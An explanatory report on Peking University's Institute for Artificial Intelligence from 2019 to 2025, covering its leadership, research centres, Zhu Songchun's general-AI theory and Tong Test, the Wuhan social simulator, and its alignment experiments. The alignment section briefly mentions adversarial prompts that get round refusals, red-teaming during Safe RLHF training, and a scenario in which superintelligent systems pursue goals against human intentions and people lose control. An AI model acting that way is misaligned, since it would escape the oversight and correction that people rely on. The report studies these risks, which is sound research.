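# Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, 2019 to 2025

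## How the institute was founded, led and organised

Peking University founded its Institute for Artificial Intelligence (北京大学人工智能研究院) in Beijing in April 2019 to connect the AI work of its many departments. The institute's dean, the computer-vision researcher Zhu Songchun, wants to build general AI (通用人工智能, translated as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI"). One of the institute's research centres works on preventing and managing the risks of advanced AI, and its researchers publish experiments on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions and values.

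The institute is easily confused with two similarly named organisations that Zhu also heads, partly because several of his colleagues hold posts in more than one place.

### The founding under Huang Ru

In a Chinese-language recruitment document from late 2023, Peking University traced its AI research to 1985, when its mathematics, computing and radio-electronics departments formed a joint information science centre. A national key laboratory for processing visual and auditory information followed in 1988, and in 2002 the university opened what it calls China's first department of intelligence science.

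University leaders announced the institute on 27 April 2019, at a conference on science and technology whose theme included "serving national strategic demand". Wei (2019) reported in *Peking University establishes the Academy for Artificial Intelligence* that the speakers included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Education, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and Beijing's science commission. The "Academy" in that title is today's "Institute", as both words translate 研究院. Huang Ru, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, became the institute's first director.

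The university wanted the institute to be a main platform for building what it called world-class intelligent disciplines, in line with a national plan for AI in universities. Wei named the mathematics and cognitive science of AI, machine perception, machine learning and brain computing as research fields. Ethics and safety are missing, but the list ends in "and so on", so their absence proves little. By November 2020 the institute was hiring in that area. Peking University's *人工智能研究院第三届青年论坛开始报名啦* (2020), a call for a forum of young researchers, listed AI governance among the open fields, with "ethics, law" in brackets, and the English version gave "responsible and ethical AI technologies" as one of the institute's purposes. A recruitment call doesn't commit an institute to much, but this one included the field more than three years before the safety centre's present name appears on a paper.

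The same call listed the institute formally as an independent entity directly under the university, so it sits alongside the schools and departments rather than within one. It has its own hiring system, with tenure-track posts for teaching professors and a separate track for full-time researchers.

### Zhu Songchun's arrival

Zhu joined the institute about seventeen months after it was founded. Born in 1968 in Ezhou, Hubei province, he studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and received his doctorate from Harvard in 1996. After short spells at Stanford and Ohio State, he moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002. A year later he shared the Marr Prize, then the highest honour in computer vision, for work on breaking images down into visual patterns. The South China Morning Post reported in *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return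 to China from US* that he had left UCLA to lead the institute.

On 24 September 2020, Zhu Song-Chun attended a working conference as the "newly appointed dean" (Bai, 2020, *Professor Zhu Song-Chun appointed dean of PKU Institute for Artificial Intelligence*). Huang Ru, by then a vice president of the university, briefed him on the institute's achievements over the past year, so the institute existed before he took over.

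The university's recruitment document names Huang as the institute's first dean and Zhu as the current one. (English pages call the post "director" or "dean", but the Chinese title, 院长, is the same for both people.) *A New Practice for Undergraduate Program in General AI* (2021), a feature on Peking University's English news site, credits Zhu with having "established" the institute, which contradicts both the recruitment document and the 2019 announcement. The claim may come from confusion with the other institute, which Zhu founded in 2020.

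Peking University's *World-class scientists give lectures on artificial intelligence* (2020) lists Huang Tiejun and Huang Gang as Zhu's vice deans in September 2020. Harry Shum, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, chaired the academic committee. In January 2021 the institute and Yuanpei College, one of the university's undergraduate colleges, set up an experimental class in general AI under Zhu's lead. A sister programme began at Tsinghua University, where Zhu also holds a chair.

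### The school, BIGAI and BAAI

The first body that outsiders confuse with the institute is the university's teaching school for AI. Huang Ru announced the school at a ceremony on 18 December 2021, almost three years after the institute was founded. Its English name has varied. Peking University (2022) used both "School of Artificial Intelligence" and "School of Intelligence" in one short news item, and Zhu (2023) used "School of Intelligent Science Technology" in *Dean's Message*. All three are translations of 智能学院.

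The school is two years and eight months younger than the institute. Roughly, the school enrols students while the institute coordinates research, but in practice the two are run jointly. The university formed the school by pooling the old department of intelligence science, the Wangxuan Institute of Computer Technology and the AI institute. Zhu heads both the school and the institute, and his *Dean's Message* (2023) on the school's site has the same date, 1 January 2023, as his message for the institute.

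The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a non-profit research organisation outside the university. Beijing's science commission promoted it with the city government's backing, and Zhu, who also heads the university's institute, founded it in 2020 and directs it. The South China Morning Post described it, while it was still being planned, as a "new and separate" institute, but the two work closely together. The university and BIGAI won approval in 2022 to build a national key laboratory for general AI together, and Peking University's *News* reports joint research by Zhu Yixin's team at the institute and Huang Siyuan's at BIGAI. A result from "Zhu Songchun's institute" may therefore come from either place or both, and only the affiliations on the paper show which.

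The third body, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), opened on 14 November 2018, five months before the institute. Its first dean was Huang Tiejun, a Peking University computer scientist (Peking University, *Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). He was a vice dean of the institute in 2020. Zhu had no part in BAAI's founding.

The university also runs an offshoot in Wuhan with the city and its East Lake high-tech zone. Zhu is the offshoot's chief scientist, and the social simulator, a large computer model of a population, belongs to it.

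### Seventeen centres, then sixteen, then four groups

The institute divides its work among research centres. In July 2022 Peking University's *Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) listed seventeen:

- Science and engineering (eleven): machine learning, robotics, multi-agent systems, computer vision, visual perception, language processing, cognition and common-sense reasoning, the mathematical foundations of AI, brain-inspired chips, software for intelligent systems, and a "smart and sustainable earth".
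- Humanities and social sciences (four): AI governance, digital humanities, computational social science, AI art.
- Medicine (two): smart public health, intelligent healthcare.

The late-2023 recruitment document lists sixteen centres. Mathematical foundations is no longer among them, and six of the remaining science centres are grouped under general AI: vision, language, cognition, multi-agent systems, robotics and machine learning. In a 2021 feature on his undergraduate programme, Zhu, the dean, had called these same six fields the necessary parts of a real intelligent agent, and the institute's organisation now reflected that view.

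The institute's current website sorts its centres into four groups: general AI, humanities and social sciences, medicine, and science. Counts of the centres are hard to date exactly because the university leaves old pages online. An undated page on the school's site still lists all seventeen centres.

### The multi-agent centre

Deng Xiaotie directs the institute's Center for Multi-Agent and Social Intelligence, and Peng Yijie is its executive director. The center studies multi-agent systems, such as traffic and markets, in which several decision-makers act at once and each one's result depends on what the others do. Yang Yaodong, whose research is largely on multi-agent learning, holds a directorship elsewhere in the institute.

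Peking University's *Artificial General Intelligence Centers* sets out four aims for the centre:

1. Basic research on how agents control, communicate, coordinate, cooperate and compete, with new theories and algorithms as the goal.
2. Industrial simulation. The centre wants to develop a "Large Management Model" that uses multi-agent systems and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding some of its actions and penalising others) to improve decisions about design, production, stock, sales and supply chains.
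3. Social intelligence, meaning the use of these methods in city management, public safety and transport.
4. "Civilization dynamics": a simulator of how societies, cultures and economies have changed through history, including the rise and fall of empires, to inform policymaking and national strategy.

The second aim fits Peng's background, since his main post is in the university's Guanghua School of Management. The fourth is by far the most ambitious, and the centre's description gives no method or timetable for it. Public safety is the only kind of safety included in the four aims. The first aim would be relevant to a researcher worried about how large numbers of AI agents might behave together, but the centre presents itself as a source of tools for managers and governments.

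### The safety and governance centre

Zhang Ping, a law professor, is director of the Center for AI Safety and Governance (人工智能安全与治理中心), and Yang Yaodong, a machine-learning researcher, is its executive director. According to Peking University's *Centers for AI+Humanities and Social Sciences*, the center's "core mission" is to prevent and manage the potential risks of cutting-edge AI through research that combines computer science, law and ethics. Its stated topics include value alignment.

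Besides addressing risk, the centre undertakes to safeguard the "healthy growth" of China's AI sector and to develop legal AI products that can reach a large market. One group can do all of this, and a legal scholar could reasonably hold that clear rules help an industry grow. But a centre that promotes an industry and sells products in it is in a different position from one that only looks for faults in that industry's products, so the word "safety" in the centre's name does not fully describe its work.

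Zhang also works on a wide range of subjects. Peking University's *Ping Zhang* lists her fields as intellectual property, internet law, personal data protection and the rules of open-source communities. In a public lecture in Shanghai, probably in 2025, she discussed topics from deepfakes in politics, courts and finance to the threats that superintelligent AI could pose to human existence. The university's report doesn't give the year, but the lecture was the twenty-first in a monthly series that began in August 2023. Answering questions afterwards, she urged faster development of China's own open-source ecosystem.

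Yang provides the technical expertise. He earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, his master's at Imperial College London and his doctorate at University College London, and was an assistant professor at King's College London before returning to China. Peking University's *Yaodong Yang* also lists a technical award from Huawei's London research institute. At the institute he leads the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab (PAIR Lab). SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a speaker's biography, describes the lab as working on decision making, strategic interaction and value alignment.

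Work under Yang's name is not necessarily the institute's, because he has other posts. The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang* lists him as chief scientist for language-model safety at BAAI and as a fellow of the Berggruen Institute's China programme for 2024–2025. A safety alignment centre at the university's Shanghai site also builds on his team's research, and Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* promotes it partly to small and medium-sized companies.

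The university's page on the safety centre gives no founding date, and searches of the university's Chinese-language pages found no notice of a founding or a change of name. The earliest dated use of the name found so far is in the first version of Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Aligner*, a paper on correcting the answers of language models, dated 4 February 2024. *Aligner* lists the centre as the affiliation of all eight authors, including Yang.

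The "AI Safety and Governance" centre probably succeeded the "AI governance" centre on the 2022 list, but this is an inference. The institute had four humanities and social science centres then and has four now. On the current site, which includes Peking University's *Center for Computational Social Science*, three closely match the old entries, and "AI Safety and Governance" appears in place of "AI governance". The late-2023 recruitment document still uses the older name, which would date the change to the winter of 2023–24 if the university had kept that text up to date. Universities often reuse such text, so the change could have come earlier. The university may also have closed one centre and opened another with different people.

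### Size and activity

These records don't include a budget for the institute or any of its centres, or show how many staff work full-time. The computational social science centre's page, for example, lists five professors of various ranks and an engineer, but not how much of their time they spend on the centre. Zhang belongs to the law school and Peng to the management school, as expected in an institute meant to coordinate people from across a university. The centres may range from large laboratories to a few colleagues grouped under one name.

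The institute's news page features recent papers from the groups of Yang, Peng and Zhu Yixin, which provide a little evidence of activity. For centres without such evidence, the lists show only that the university named them and included them in the organisation chart.

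## Zhu Songchun's theory of general AI, multi-agent research and the Wuhan simulator

Zhu Songchun sums up his programme for general AI as "small data, big task". He thinks an intelligent system should learn from few examples and then cope with many different situations, as a person does. He contrasts this with the "large data for small tasks" of statistical AI, in which engineers train a system for a narrow job on a huge number of examples. Zhu helped to build the statistical approach he now criticises. According to the abstract of *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, his 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he worked on that approach from the early 1990s and has argued for the alternative since 2010. His idea therefore predates ChatGPT and didn't start as a reply to American language models.

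Zhu compares language models to parrots, which can repeat many words, and general AI to crows, which work out how to reach their own goals in the real world. The comparison appears in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, which reprints a March 2025 feature from *Science* magazine. BIGAI and the institute supported the article, so it is closer to a statement of Zhu's position than to independent reporting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that BIGAI had chosen not to build very large language models.

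The term "small task" fits an image classifier but poorly describes a model that can translate, write programs and answer legal questions. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, accepted that language models generalise across tasks, though only within language. Developers have since weakened that limit by adding images and tools. Zhu doesn't reject large models altogether. In a March 2025 speech quoted in *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), he described a "symbiosis" in which large models would supply perception and memory, like a human subconscious, and his team would build the reasoning and decision-making on top. In a January 2025 interview with Yuan (*Song-Chun Zhu*, 2025), he complained that people treat data, computing power and large models as all that is needed and neglect better algorithms.

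### Three features of general AI

Zhu told Yuan that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, must notice for itself what needs doing, and must make decisions based on its own values rather than being passively driven by data.

Peng and colleagues defend the demand for unlimited tasks by arguing that if 100 tasks don't make a system general, 101 won't either, and so on for every larger number. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap of sand. It shows that generality has no sharp threshold, not that it requires unlimited tasks. The argument works better as a reason to test systems on tasks that their developers couldn't have prepared for.

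Zhu describes the ability to notice tasks with a Chinese expression for people who see what needs to be done (眼里有活儿). Peng and colleagues imagine a household robot that finds a baby crying on the floor. Nobody has told the robot to do anything, and no list of instructions could cover every such event. BIGAI's demonstration is Tongtong, a simulated little girl. Zhu claimed in the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024) that Tongtong can grasp people's intentions and offer help when they are busy.

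In Zhu's theory, values give a system its reasons to act. Zhu argued in CGTN's *Chinese philosophy aligns well with development of AI* (2023) that a machine without needs doesn't know what to do, and he calls the value system its "heart", a term he takes from the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming. In an example from Peng and colleagues, hunger gives a monkey the goal of getting bananas, and it climbs the tree because gravity stops it from jumping two metres. Zhu's agents are supposed to have preferences that persist from one task to the next, such as preferring tidiness to mess or cooperation to competition. This is a broader meaning of "value" than in reinforcement learning, where it is the reward that a system can expect from a given situation if it follows a given strategy.

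Zhu combines these parts in his CUV framework. C is the cognitive architecture, which handles reasoning and learning. U and V are sets of functions for the agent's abilities and values, respectively. Each possible agent is a point in the space that the three define, and it moves through that space as it learns. Peng and colleagues also require an agent to understand cause and effect and to have a real or simulated body.

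### Why Zhu thinks such a system would be safer

Zhu's design keeps an agent's values in a separate component, whereas training spreads whatever preferences a large language model has across billions of numbers, where nobody can simply read them off. Engineers could in principle inspect and correct the values in Zhu's design, and restrict what the agent may do until they trust it. At a 2023 panel, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Zhu how people could keep such agents under control. Zhu replied that developers could loosen an agent's abilities and values gradually, just as they first keep robots in a "cage" and then widen their permissions. He added that an agent would be easier to control if people could represent its architecture explicitly.

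Gradual release is sensible, but it gives value-driven agents no advantage, because developers can release language models gradually too. The case for these agents depends on whether their values can be inspected. Peng and colleagues allow the values to be "explicit, implicit, or mixed", and suggest that an agent might learn implicit values from people's preferences. An agent with implicit values could be as hard to inspect as a language model. Zhu's plan to use large models for perception raises a similar difficulty, because an agent that values a baby's safety can't protect a baby that an opaque component fails to recognise.

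An agent that sets its own tasks also has more opportunities to do something that nobody asked for. Peng and colleagues seem to recognise this danger, because they call for systems independent of the agent to constrain the tasks it generates. Neither their paper nor the *Science* feature compares the safety of a value-driven agent with that of a language model. Zhu has given a reason to try the design, but no experiment yet supports his claim.

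### The Tong Test

Peng and colleagues proposed the Tong Test to measure how far a system has come towards general AI. (通, *tong*, is the first character of the Chinese word for "general".) They define a task as a pair of sets,

T = (φ_initial, φ_target),

where φ_initial contains the acceptable starting situations and φ_target the situations that count as success. Each set has the form

φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, …, k}.

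Here s is a complete state of the simulated world, each f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is the value that feature must have. For the task of filling a cup, the feature is the amount of water in the cup, which must be zero at the start and a cupful at the end. Other features, such as the position of the chairs, don't matter. A computer can generate endless new tasks by combining objects, people and features.

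The test rates five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning) and values, each on a scale of five levels. The levels for values rise from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. A system's level on each scale is that of the hardest task it can complete, so the result is six numbers. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in reasoning and motor skills.

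The examiners test values by leaving out the instruction. They might put the system in a room with a cup at the edge of a table and watch whether it moves the cup to a safer spot. One such scene is weak evidence of the system's values, because it might move the cup because it cares about safety, because it likes order, or because its training included cups near edges. Examiners would need many varied scenes to tell these explanations apart.

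All this takes place in a three-dimensional virtual world built with video-game software, and people can enter it through virtual-reality headsets. The platform generates new scenes for each test so that nobody can train a system on the answers. If a system lacks an ability, such as movement, the platform supplies a ready-made module. Examiners need these modules to test a language model, but its score then partly reflects how well the modules work.

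The 2024 paper is a proposal and includes no scores for any system. Zhu's conference abstract rates Tongtong at the level of a three- or four-year-old child. By September 2025, BIGAI, which built both the agent and the test, was describing Tongtong as a six-year-old. Neither announcement includes the scores behind the age.

In 2026, Peng Yujia and colleagues at Peking University and BIGAI published detailed results for other systems in a Chinese psychology journal. They asked parents of children aged three to six to rate 124 behaviours on a scale from "cannot do it at all" (−2) to "can do it completely" (2), and received 333 valid questionnaires. From these behaviours they chose eight tasks and built them in a simulated home, which they connected to four models that can process images: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and ByteDance's Doubao. Each model attempted each task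 ten times, with each attempt scored out of ten.

Six-year-olds averaged more than 50 points out of 100 on every task. Some models also passed 50 at packing a suitcase, where the difference from the children wasn't statistically significant. The models scored around 30 at tidying a desk, choosing a present, sorting objects and understanding what buttons do, and lower at building with blocks, doing a jigsaw and cleaning a room. GPT-4o was the best model on five of the eight tasks.

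The gap on the blocks and the jigsaw is believable, but the comparison with a child's age isn't. Both groups were scored on a 100-point scale, but the children's scores came mainly from their parents' opinions, while researchers marked the models by hand. The team also removed tasks that are too easy for machines, such as counting to ten, which is reasonable in a search for weaknesses but makes any machine look younger. The team disclosed that it had relied on parents' ratings and hadn't checked how consistent the marking was. The study didn't test Tongtong, and because the models normally received a written instruction, the results show little about whether a system can find tasks for itself.

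*TongSIM* (2025) introduces an open-source simulator with 115 indoor scenes and large city environments, and points to similar weaknesses in agents. Its benchmarks include cooperating with other agents and moving politely among people. Agents did well at particular tasks but were poor at long-range planning, complex spatial reasoning and following social norms.

### What multi-agent research studies

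The last of those weaknesses matters only when an agent shares its environment with other agents. Peking University's *Multi-Agent* (2022) describes multi-agent research as a mixture of reinforcement learning and game theory. A small game shows the kind of problem the field deals with.

Suppose two boats share a lake, and each can fish lightly or heavily. The table gives their yearly catches in tonnes, with the first boat's catch first.

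| | Second boat fishes lightly | Second boat fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **First boat fishes lightly** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **First boat fishes heavily** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the second boat fishes lightly, the first gets 14 tonnes by fishing heavily and 10 by fishing lightly. If the second fishes heavily, the first gets 5 tonnes by fishing heavily and 2 by fishing lightly. Fishing heavily is better for the first boat either way, and the same is true for the second. Both therefore fish heavily and get 5 tonnes each, when they could have had 10 each by fishing lightly. Neither has made a mistake, and making the agents cleverer wouldn't help.

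One remedy is to change the rules. If the authorities take 5 tonnes from any boat that fishes heavily, heavy fishing yields 9 tonnes when the neighbour fishes lightly and nothing when the neighbour fishes heavily. Light fishing yields 10 and 2 tonnes in the same cases, so both boats fish lightly. Another remedy is to change the agents' goals so that each boat values its own catch plus a fraction *w* of its neighbour's. If the neighbour fishes lightly, fishing lightly is then worth 10 + 10*w* and fishing heavily 14 + 2*w*, so light fishing is better when *w* is more than one half. If the neighbour fishes heavily, the values are 2 + 14*w* and 5 + 5*w*, so light fishing is better when *w* is more than one third. An agent that values its neighbour's catch more than half as much as its own will therefore always fish lightly.

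BIGAI's *Multi-Agent System* lists research on both remedies, including a paper on designing rules with a "social world model" and another on balancing altruism with self-interest through empathy. The second remedy also connects this field to Zhu's theory, since *w* is a very simple value function. The list doesn't include affiliations, so the university's institute may not have contributed to some of these papers.

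### The Wuhan simulator

The large-scale social simulator applies these ideas to a whole district. The Peking University–Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in November 2022, led the project under its executive director, Wu Zhiqiang, a former engineering professor at Wright State University in Ohio. Wu announced in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete, and the Wuhan institute released version 1.0 that October.

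The fullest account of how the simulator works is another *Science* feature, which the developers republished in 北京大学武汉人工智能研究院's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025). The simulator draws on de-identified data about 1.18 million people in Optics Valley, a high-tech zone of about 518 square kilometres in Wuhan. The developers create simulated agents in layers, with citizens at the bottom, organisations such as companies and schools above them, and governments at the top. Each agent has its own C, U and V, so a simulated school has aims and abilities, as a simulated pupil does. As the agents interact, families, businesses and institutions are supposed to form and change.

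A planner could use such a model to try out a new bus route or an evacuation plan before spending money on it. Zhu told Yuan that simulators could get around the social sciences' inability to run experiments. In November 2024 *Science and Technology Daily*, using information from Peking University's Wuhan institute, listed traffic simulation, internet security and the allocation of public resources as uses. Hannas and colleagues report that at the launch Zhu also spoke of monitoring population flow and of "early warning". A state newspaper's headline added the prevention of school bullying.

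The same *Science and Technology Daily* article calls the simulator's projections precise and claims that it can assess global policies because it integrates data from several countries. The 2025 feature describes the simulator as limited to one urban setting in China, so the second claim is either wrong or describes something still to come. Neither account reports a test of the simulator's precision. It would be fairly simple to test by giving the simulator data up to a certain date, having it predict traffic or job moves for the following year, and comparing its predictions both with what happened and with a simple projection of past trends. The only seemingly independent praise in the feature came from Lü Peng, president of the Asian Social Simulation Association, who called the simulator a way to improve public policy. He isn't really an outsider, because the Chinese version of the feature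 also names him as joint leader, with Zhu, of a team at the Wuhan institute.

Researchers elsewhere in China treat accuracy as an open problem. In a January 2025 funding guide, the National Natural Science Foundation of China asked applicants to develop ways to assess whether simulated data are credible. *Large-Scale Social Simulators*, a 2026 Chinese overview, treats validation as a main subject, but its chief example is AgentSociety, a simulator from Tsinghua University. AgentSociety uses language models to drive its simulated people (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), and Zhu's team contrasts that technology with its own. Evidence that AgentSociety is accurate would therefore be only weak evidence that the Wuhan simulator is.

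### Party values and surveillance

Hannas and colleagues at CSET see the project as a step towards "total management" of society. They argue that its developers build values into it partly to protect the Chinese Communist Party's priorities, and that Wuhan is a trial for the whole country. The developers describe it as a laboratory for public policy that will help people and AI to live together.

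The evidence for the claim about party values is thin. Hannas and colleagues cite an earlier CSET report and the Tong Test paper by Peng and colleagues, whose scale includes "social value" and "group value". But Peng and colleagues take that scale from Western psychology, including Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and don't mention the party. They want AI to follow the values of human society rather than those of "specific individuals or organizations". However, a plan for ideological control probably wouldn't appear in an English-language academic paper.

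The criticism also confuses the values of simulated residents with the values used to judge outcomes. To predict how residents will react to a policy, a simulator needs simulated residents with the same values as real ones, including any dislike of the government. If they were all loyal citizens, officials would get bad forecasts. The party's priorities are more likely to have an influence when officials decide which simulated outcome is best. Zhu's hope that simulators will help find governance models "suited to China's national conditions" is broad enough to allow this, and none of the published descriptions limits that influence.

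CSET's claims about surveillance are better supported, because the developers themselves advertise early warning and the monitoring of population flow. De-identification protects residents only if nobody can match the records to names again, and detailed data about where people live and travel often makes that matching possible. In their descriptions, the developers don't explain how they removed the identities or who may use the data. Zhu denies that the simulator is a "city brain" or a "city digital twin", terms for systems that Chinese cities use to monitor and manage themselves. Yet Chen Shuo, the head of BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said in March 2025 that the simulator uses "digital twin technology". The two statements are compatible if the technology is only one component, but Chen's statement makes Zhu's denial less reassuring.

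Some of the other connections CSET draws are weaker. Hannas and colleagues treat AgentSociety as continued development of the Wuhan simulator, and take AgentSociety's study of how inflammatory messages spread as a hint of the project's direction. Tsinghua is a partner in the Wuhan project, so a connection is possible, but the two systems use different technology, and social scientists in many countries study how such messages spread.

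There is also little sign so far that officials use the simulator to govern. The September 2025 feature describes Optics Valley as a place to test how AI agents might "eventually support" complex decisions, but it names no policy that officials have chosen or dropped because of a simulation. The finished product it describes is a virtual-reality hall where visitors walk through human history with AI companions. The hall won a UNESCO award for heritage education. The Wuhan institute plans to open the simulator to researchers from other countries, who could then check its forecasts.

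## Experiments on aligning language models

Yang Yaodong's group tries to make existing language models safer by training them further. Zhu, the institute's dean, compares such models to a parrot and wants to build a new type of agent instead.

Yang came to alignment from multi-agent learning, game theory and robotics, and his team won a 2022 contest in dexterous manipulation. In the second half of 2023 the group published a dataset, a training method and a survey of alignment research. The new subject overlapped with the old ones because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The group could borrow from "safe reinforcement learning", in which a system earns as much reward as it can while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit.

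### The survey and its four aims

The survey came out last, on 30 October 2023, but it explains what the group means by alignment. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, give an aligned system four aims, which they abbreviate as RICE:

- **Robustness:** the system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack, for instance when a user writes a prompt designed to get round its refusals.
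- **Interpretability:** people can understand how the system reasons, and it doesn't conceal its reasoning.
- **Controllability:** people can direct the system, correct it and shut it down.
- **Ethicality:** the system respects the norms and values of society.

The survey doesn't rank the aims, although they can conflict. For example, a fully controllable system would carry out an unethical order from its owner, and the definitions don't establish which aim should take priority. RICE is broader than the older standard of "helpful, honest and harmless", which doesn't cover shutdown. Yet the group's main experiments of 2023 and 2024 mostly measured helpfulness and harmlessness, and none tested whether a model would accept correction or shutdown.

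In their survey, Ji and colleagues divide the field into "forward alignment", which means training a system to behave well, and "backward alignment", which means checking the result and governing its use. Developers use what they learn from the checks in the next round of training. Ji and colleagues also take the risk of human extinction seriously, and describe a path to disaster in which people build superintelligent systems, the systems pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human intentions, and people lose control of the future.

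People outside the institute also worked on the survey. Its 24 authors include Zhu; Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory; and Guo Yike, the provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Three more came from Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China and disclosed their part when it announced the survey in its *AI Safety in China #4*. RICE has had some use beyond this group. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) takes up the four aims and argues that a system able to predict the effects of its actions would be better able to meet them.

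### BeaverTails

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose which of two answers is better. If a user asks how to make an illegal drug, one answer might give full instructions and the other refuse. The first is more helpful but the second is safer, so a single overall choice depends on how the annotator happens to weigh helpfulness against safety.

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of a model's answers separately. They had Alpaca-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, answer provocative questions taken largely from a collection by the American company Anthropic. About 70 annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to child abuse, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for each quality.

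The dataset contains 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62.39% on which answer was more helpful and 60.91% on which was more harmless. Random guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement, so the rankings are noisy.

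The group tested the data by training Alpaca-7B on an early portion of it and using GPT-4 to compare the retrained model's answers with the original's. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers.

| Training | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF with separate labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Ordinary RLHF with one combined label | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Ordinary RLHF with Anthropic's earlier data | 64.93% | 66.21% |

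Training with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness worked well, but this comparison doesn't isolate the labels' effect. Safe RLHF also balances the two qualities differently during training, which may account for some of the gain.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set out that method in full. They first train two scoring models on the annotators' labels. The reward model scores how helpful an answer is. The cost model scores how harmful it is, with positive numbers for harmful answers and negative numbers for harmless ones. The language model then has to solve this problem:

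maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a question, y is the model's answer, R is the reward, C is the cost and E means the average over many questions and answers. The number d sets how strict the limit is. To solve the problem, the algorithm gives each answer the score

R − λC,

where λ is a price on harm. While the average cost is over the limit, the algorithm raises λ. Once the average is safely below the limit, it lowers λ again, so that the model can concentrate on being helpful.

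An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the model can give answer A, which is more helpful but harmful, or answer B.

| | Reward | Cost | Score when λ = 0 | Score when λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Answer B** | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |

With λ = 0, harm doesn't affect the score, so A scores higher than B, 3 to 2. With λ = 2, B scores higher, 3 to 1. The scores are equal when 3 − λ = 2 + 0.5λ, or λ = 2/3. The weight λ works like the fine on heavy fishing in the lake example, except that the algorithm keeps adjusting λ until average harm falls within the limit.

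A limit on average cost can still allow harmful answers. If the model gave answer A one time in three and answer B otherwise, its average cost would be zero, so it would meet a limit of zero even though a third of its answers were harmful. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to meet the limit, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. In the second and third rounds of training they tightened the limit to −3, which leaves less room for harmful answers but does not rule them out.

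The experiment again started from Alpaca-7B. In each of three rounds, the group collected new labels, trained new scoring models and then trained the language model. From the second round, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training prompts. On the group's evaluation questions, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, against 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. Helpfulness also rose, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. On a chess-style rating scale, human judges rated Beaver-v3 about 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268.

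The group also trained models with the penalty for harmful answers fixed at seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Extreme weights made the answers either less helpful or more harmful, and even the middle weights did worse than an adjustable one when GPT-4 judged the answers. This comparison is the best evidence for the method, because it changes only how the training uses the labels. The fall in harmful answers from 53% to 2% is less impressive than it looks, since Alpaca-7B, the starting model, had little safety training. Dai and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, and noted that their base model predated Meta's Llama 2.

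Later researchers have tried to give the method mathematical guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but criticises it for giving no formal guarantee that the finished model is likely to respect its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two related algorithms, proves that they converge on the best solution, and covers continuing conversations as well as single exchanges. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) extends the requirement to every version of the model that runs during training, including the variants that the algorithm tries out to collect feedback.

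These guarantees depend on the quality of the human feedback. If annotators overlook a kind of harm, a model can stay within its limit and still cause that harm.

### Aligner

Safe RLHF changes the language model's parameters, so it requires access to them and a good deal of computing power. For Aligner, Ji and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a small second model to read a question and the first model's answer and write a corrected answer. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections used in training, keeping answers that were already good. The small model first learned to copy answers and then to correct them.

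Aligner's main attraction is that it saves resources. The group estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model with RLHF takes 22.5 times the resources of training a seven-billion-parameter Aligner, which can then be used with other models. The group attached Aligners of three sizes to 11 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and a Beaver model from the Safe RLHF project.

According to the paper's abstract, the seven-billion-parameter version of Aligner improved helpfulness by an average of 68.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. The results section gives a helpfulness gain of 21.9%. Both helpfulness figures match averages in the paper's results, but the higher one comes from tests of empathy and reasoning, while the lower one comes from the same two sets of safety questions as the harmlessness figure. The lower figure is therefore the right one for judging whether Aligner makes a model safer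 without making it less useful.

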